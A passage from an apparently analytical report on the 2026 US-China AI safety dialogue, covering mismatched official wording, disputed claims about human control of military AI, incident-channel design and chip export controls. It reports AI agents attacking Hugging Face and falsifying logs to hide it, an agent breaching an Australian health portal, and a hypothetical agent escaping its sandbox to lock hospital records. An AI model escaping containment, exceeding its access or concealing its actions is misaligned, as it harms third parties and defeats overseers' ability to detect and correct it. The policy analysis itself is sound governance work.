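| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI" | Artificial intelligence |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Communication channel for AI-related incidents |
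| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports, but the Chinese text uses the ordinary term for AI. The difference could affect what counts as an incident. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, though Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In the usual sense, an "SI incident" would require a system that probably does not exist yet, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify. Under the Chinese wording, even a faulty chatbot could cause an "AI-related incident".

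Both governments presumably mean something between these extremes. The people who run the channel will still need a list of incidents that is the same in English and Chinese. Even the scientists' London statement, whose signatories were trying to agree, had different figures in its two languages.

The dates also differ slightly. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese, and one in December would fit neither.

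ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations less dependent on the two presidents.

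On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue the AI dialogue. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, he also insisted on the UN's central role and described talks with Washington as part of building a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". For China, the dialogue is therefore partly a way to improve relations with the United States, which could make the dialogue easier to start but also easier to suspend when relations worsen.

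### What rests on Bessent's word

The September texts mention neither model testing nor military AI. Bessent added both in November.

He spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between "our two systems". Of all official plans since 2023, this exchange on testing comes closest to the work that the network of safety institutes does without China.

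China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he wanted more cooperation in trade, technology and contacts between people, and warned that the road ahead would be winding. The article attributes the plan to compare testing methods only to Bessent. A Chinese official may have agreed to the plan in private, but Beijing does not seem to have announced it.

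Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and drug control. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The White House had not published its own account when the first reports appeared.

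The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on human control of military action. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote about human control of AI in general but did not mention specific limits on military systems.

It is also unclear what the agreement would require, because Bessent described it in several ways. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

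These are different rules. If a general approves an attack by 200 drones and the drones choose their own targets, a person was involved in launching the attack but not in the 200 or more decisions about targets. The attack would satisfy Bessent's last version but break his first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

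Even a person who approves every strike may not have much control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to keep human review short. American commanders would also be tempted to keep it short.

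Most likely, Xi made his general statement about human control and Bessent applied it to war, either because the presidents discussed war or because he thought the statement covered it. Either way, the understanding has much less standing than the one reached in Lima, which has a specific subject and which both governments affirmed. The newer understanding would be more credible if Beijing repeated Bessent's wording or if the two armed forces included it in their memorandum.

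### The round due in November

Before the Shenzhen summit, VOA reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would likely take place during or around it. Taiwan's United Daily News later reported that the two sides had confirmed a round for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism. Their teams had held several meetings, some online, about the agenda and who would attend.

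By 4 December neither government seemed to have given a public account of that meeting, so there was no known list of participants or results. In a caption on 24 November, Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month, which suggests that the presidents' talks in Shenzhen did not count as the promised round.

The round may have taken place quietly, the governments may have postponed it, or the Taiwanese report may have been wrong. A quiet meeting would be a change, because both sides confirmed the New York round within about a day. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had set a modest standard for November, which was that each country should begin to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. No public information shows whether the governments met even that standard.

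The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the meeting as days away, so there are no results yet.

Military contacts are easier to follow. The same article reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Progress on the military memorandum had still been slow, partly because American officials disagreed about it. An agreement on AI incidents will probably be slow too, given how long it takes to agree on accidents between ships and aircraft, even after years of experience with them.

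### An AI agent in a hospital network

A hypothetical example shows how much of the incident channel the two governments still have to design. An American company in San Francisco is testing an AI agent on a Friday in January. At six in the evening, which is ten on Saturday morning in China, the agent gets out of its test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks the patient records.

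Somebody first has to detect what happened. The hospital's technicians can see that the files are locked, but they may think ordinary criminals did it. The company is more likely to recognise its own agent, unless the agent has hidden its tracks. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for that attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. At that speed, the company would not know about the Chengdu attack for a week.

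The company then has to tell its own government. The two governments have not announced which agency would receive the report or when it would be due. If the United States copied the EU code's two-day deadline for disruptions of critical infrastructure, and detection took a week, the US government might learn of the attack on the hospital nine days after it happened.

Paul Triolo, the consultant who thinks both countries need reporting rules for their own companies, suggested that existing safety institutions could run the channel. In the United States that could be CAISI, and in China it would probably have to be a ministry or one of CnAISDA's members.

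Officials must next decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. Triolo thinks the trigger will probably be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Chengdu case meets both tests. If the agent had read the patient records but left the hospital running, Triolo's test would still require a warning, though Chan's might not. VOA mentions a real case of this kind, in which Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

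A low threshold for warnings could produce so many that officials stop paying attention, while a high one could delay a warning until the damage is done. The governments could have technicians exchange brief notices about unauthorised access and senior officials exchange urgent warnings about serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks the two leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

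Washington then has to send the warning. Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that no public statement specifies who would staff the channel. If a company files a report on a Friday night, staffing could determine whether anyone in Washington reads it before Monday.

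The phrase "its models" is also hard to apply. If the American company had built its agent on a Chinese open-weight model, officials in each country could reasonably expect the other to send the warning. The company's government would be the better choice because it can demand the records, but nobody has announced such a rule.

A useful warning would include the time of the attack, the addresses the agent used and the software flaw it exploited. The flaw is the most sensitive part. The hospital needs to know it to repair its systems, but anyone else who learned of it could attack other hospitals. Triolo said that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could agree to share only what the victim needs for repairs and to withhold the agent's full record, which might also reveal how the model finds flaws.

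Finally, Beijing has to reply. It might thank Washington, ask for the full record, demand compensation, or suspect that the "accident" was a cover for spying. Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, but in Chengdu the two could look the same. An early warning would help Beijing believe the attack was an accident, because a spy would be unlikely to report it. A warning would be much less convincing if it arrived after Chinese investigators had traced the attack to San Francisco.

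There is no public rule on how soon a government must acknowledge a warning, whether it must share what it finds, or whether it may retaliate in the meantime. The channel's purpose is public, but every step in the example still needs a procedure. The joint exercises that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed would be a low-effort way to find such gaps before a real incident exposes them.

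### What brought the governments back

The 2026 talks may have happened because the summits had stopped being a forum for safety, because new models and incidents had alarmed both governments, or because the trade truce had made talks possible. The dates help to distinguish between these explanations.

The summits' turn away from safety is the weakest explanation for the direct talks. Safety had lost its central place by the Paris summit in February 2025, but the US and China did not agree to official talks for another 15 months. Their first period of talks also coincided with the summits that dealt most with safety. The Woodside meeting came two weeks after Bletchley, and the Geneva talks took place a week before the Seoul summit. If the two governments used direct talks as a substitute for the summits, they should have talked more after Paris than before it.

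The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times cited Mythos, not the New Delhi summit of February 2026, as the reason for reviving the talks, although the presidents agreed to talk three months after the summit. An annual summit would not have been much use for a hotline anyway, because a hotline has to work all year.

There is much better evidence that the new models and incidents helped bring about the talks. About five weeks passed between the Mythos announcement and the agreement in Beijing. Sullivan, whose advice the Trump administration had ignored for more than a year, said its attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". After the attack on Hugging Face, Bessent linked the hotline to runaway agents, so events seem to have influenced what the governments discussed as well as when they met.

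But this evidence comes mostly from Americans. Chinese statements attribute the dialogue to the understanding between the two presidents. Guo called it a way of spreading AI's benefits and stabilising relations, and did not mention any particular model. Chinese officials might be reluctant to admit that an American product had alarmed them, but they may also have had other reasons to agree to talk.

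The trade truce alone cannot explain the timing. By Bessent's account, relations had been stable since autumn 2025, and the truce had been in force for about five months before Mythos without producing AI talks. The two governments had met in Geneva without such a truce, though only after their presidents had met. Good relations between the presidents therefore seem to matter more than a trade agreement.

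The truce explains the form of the talks much better. Trade negotiators run them, the first round was part of a trade meeting, and the presidents settled the results at summits where tariffs and farm goods were also on the agenda. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". Without those regular meetings, alarm over Mythos might have led to speeches but no further contact, as happened after DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025.

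Mythos and the later incidents thus gave the governments a reason to discuss safety, and better relations gave them an opportunity. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the truce now runs until 10 January 2027. If the AI dialogue continues after the truce ends, it depends less on trade than its beginnings suggest. If both stop together, Mythos will seem to have prompted the talks more than sustained them.

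### The November chip restrictions

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) describes measures to prevent smuggling and to keep Chinese companies from renting computing power from data centres in third countries. Earlier rules had limited the chips a company could buy, but a developer in Beijing could still rent chips in another country to train a model.

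Chinese officials objected but did not cancel the summit. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China could also have let its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States expire later that month. Xi instead welcomed Trump at the airport and pledged more cooperation on AI. A complaint about chips had taken over the discussion in Geneva, but in Shenzhen the presidents still discussed AI safety despite a new set of restrictions.

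The talks may have become more durable because both governments now see frontier AI as a danger to themselves. Alternatively, China may have had little to lose, because the talks had not yet required it to do anything difficult. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing wanted above all to prevent further export controls and saw Trump as its best option. On that view, Beijing cooperated on AI partly to stay on good terms with him.

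Bessent has treated chips and safety as separate issues. He said on 20 November that human control of military action had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. But Bloomberg reported that his department had helped to draft the new restrictions. He Lifeng therefore has to discuss how to test models safely with Bessent, who is also trying to keep China from training better ones. McGuire had predicted that the presidents' diplomacy would weaken export controls, and the November measures are evidence against that.

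The restrictions could limit the talks even if neither side walks out. A Chinese official who thinks Washington wants to hold China back will be careful about revealing what a Chinese model can do, since Washington might use it to justify the next restriction. Pre-release testing, which Bessent wants to discuss, produces this kind of information.

The restrictions may also make Chinese models harder to observe. Alibaba and Tencent have told investors that Chinese laboratories will increasingly need domestic chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's chips for its next flagship models. When a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia or Singapore, the data centre's operator at least knows that it has a large customer. When the company trains at home on Huawei chips, Americans will probably know less about it and depend more on what Beijing tells them. The restrictions have reportedly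 slowed the development of some Chinese models, which gives American officials more time, but they could also increase the need for a channel where the two governments can discuss incidents candidly.

On 4 December, Guo accused countries that abuse export controls of creating a "technological iron curtain". China has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. Both governments now want to restrict the spread of technology they consider dangerous, but a rule against exporting a hacking tool does not require its maker to test it or to warn anyone if it escapes.

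Washington may become less accommodating in January, when the new Congress takes office and the trade truce expires. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press the administration for stricter chip controls.
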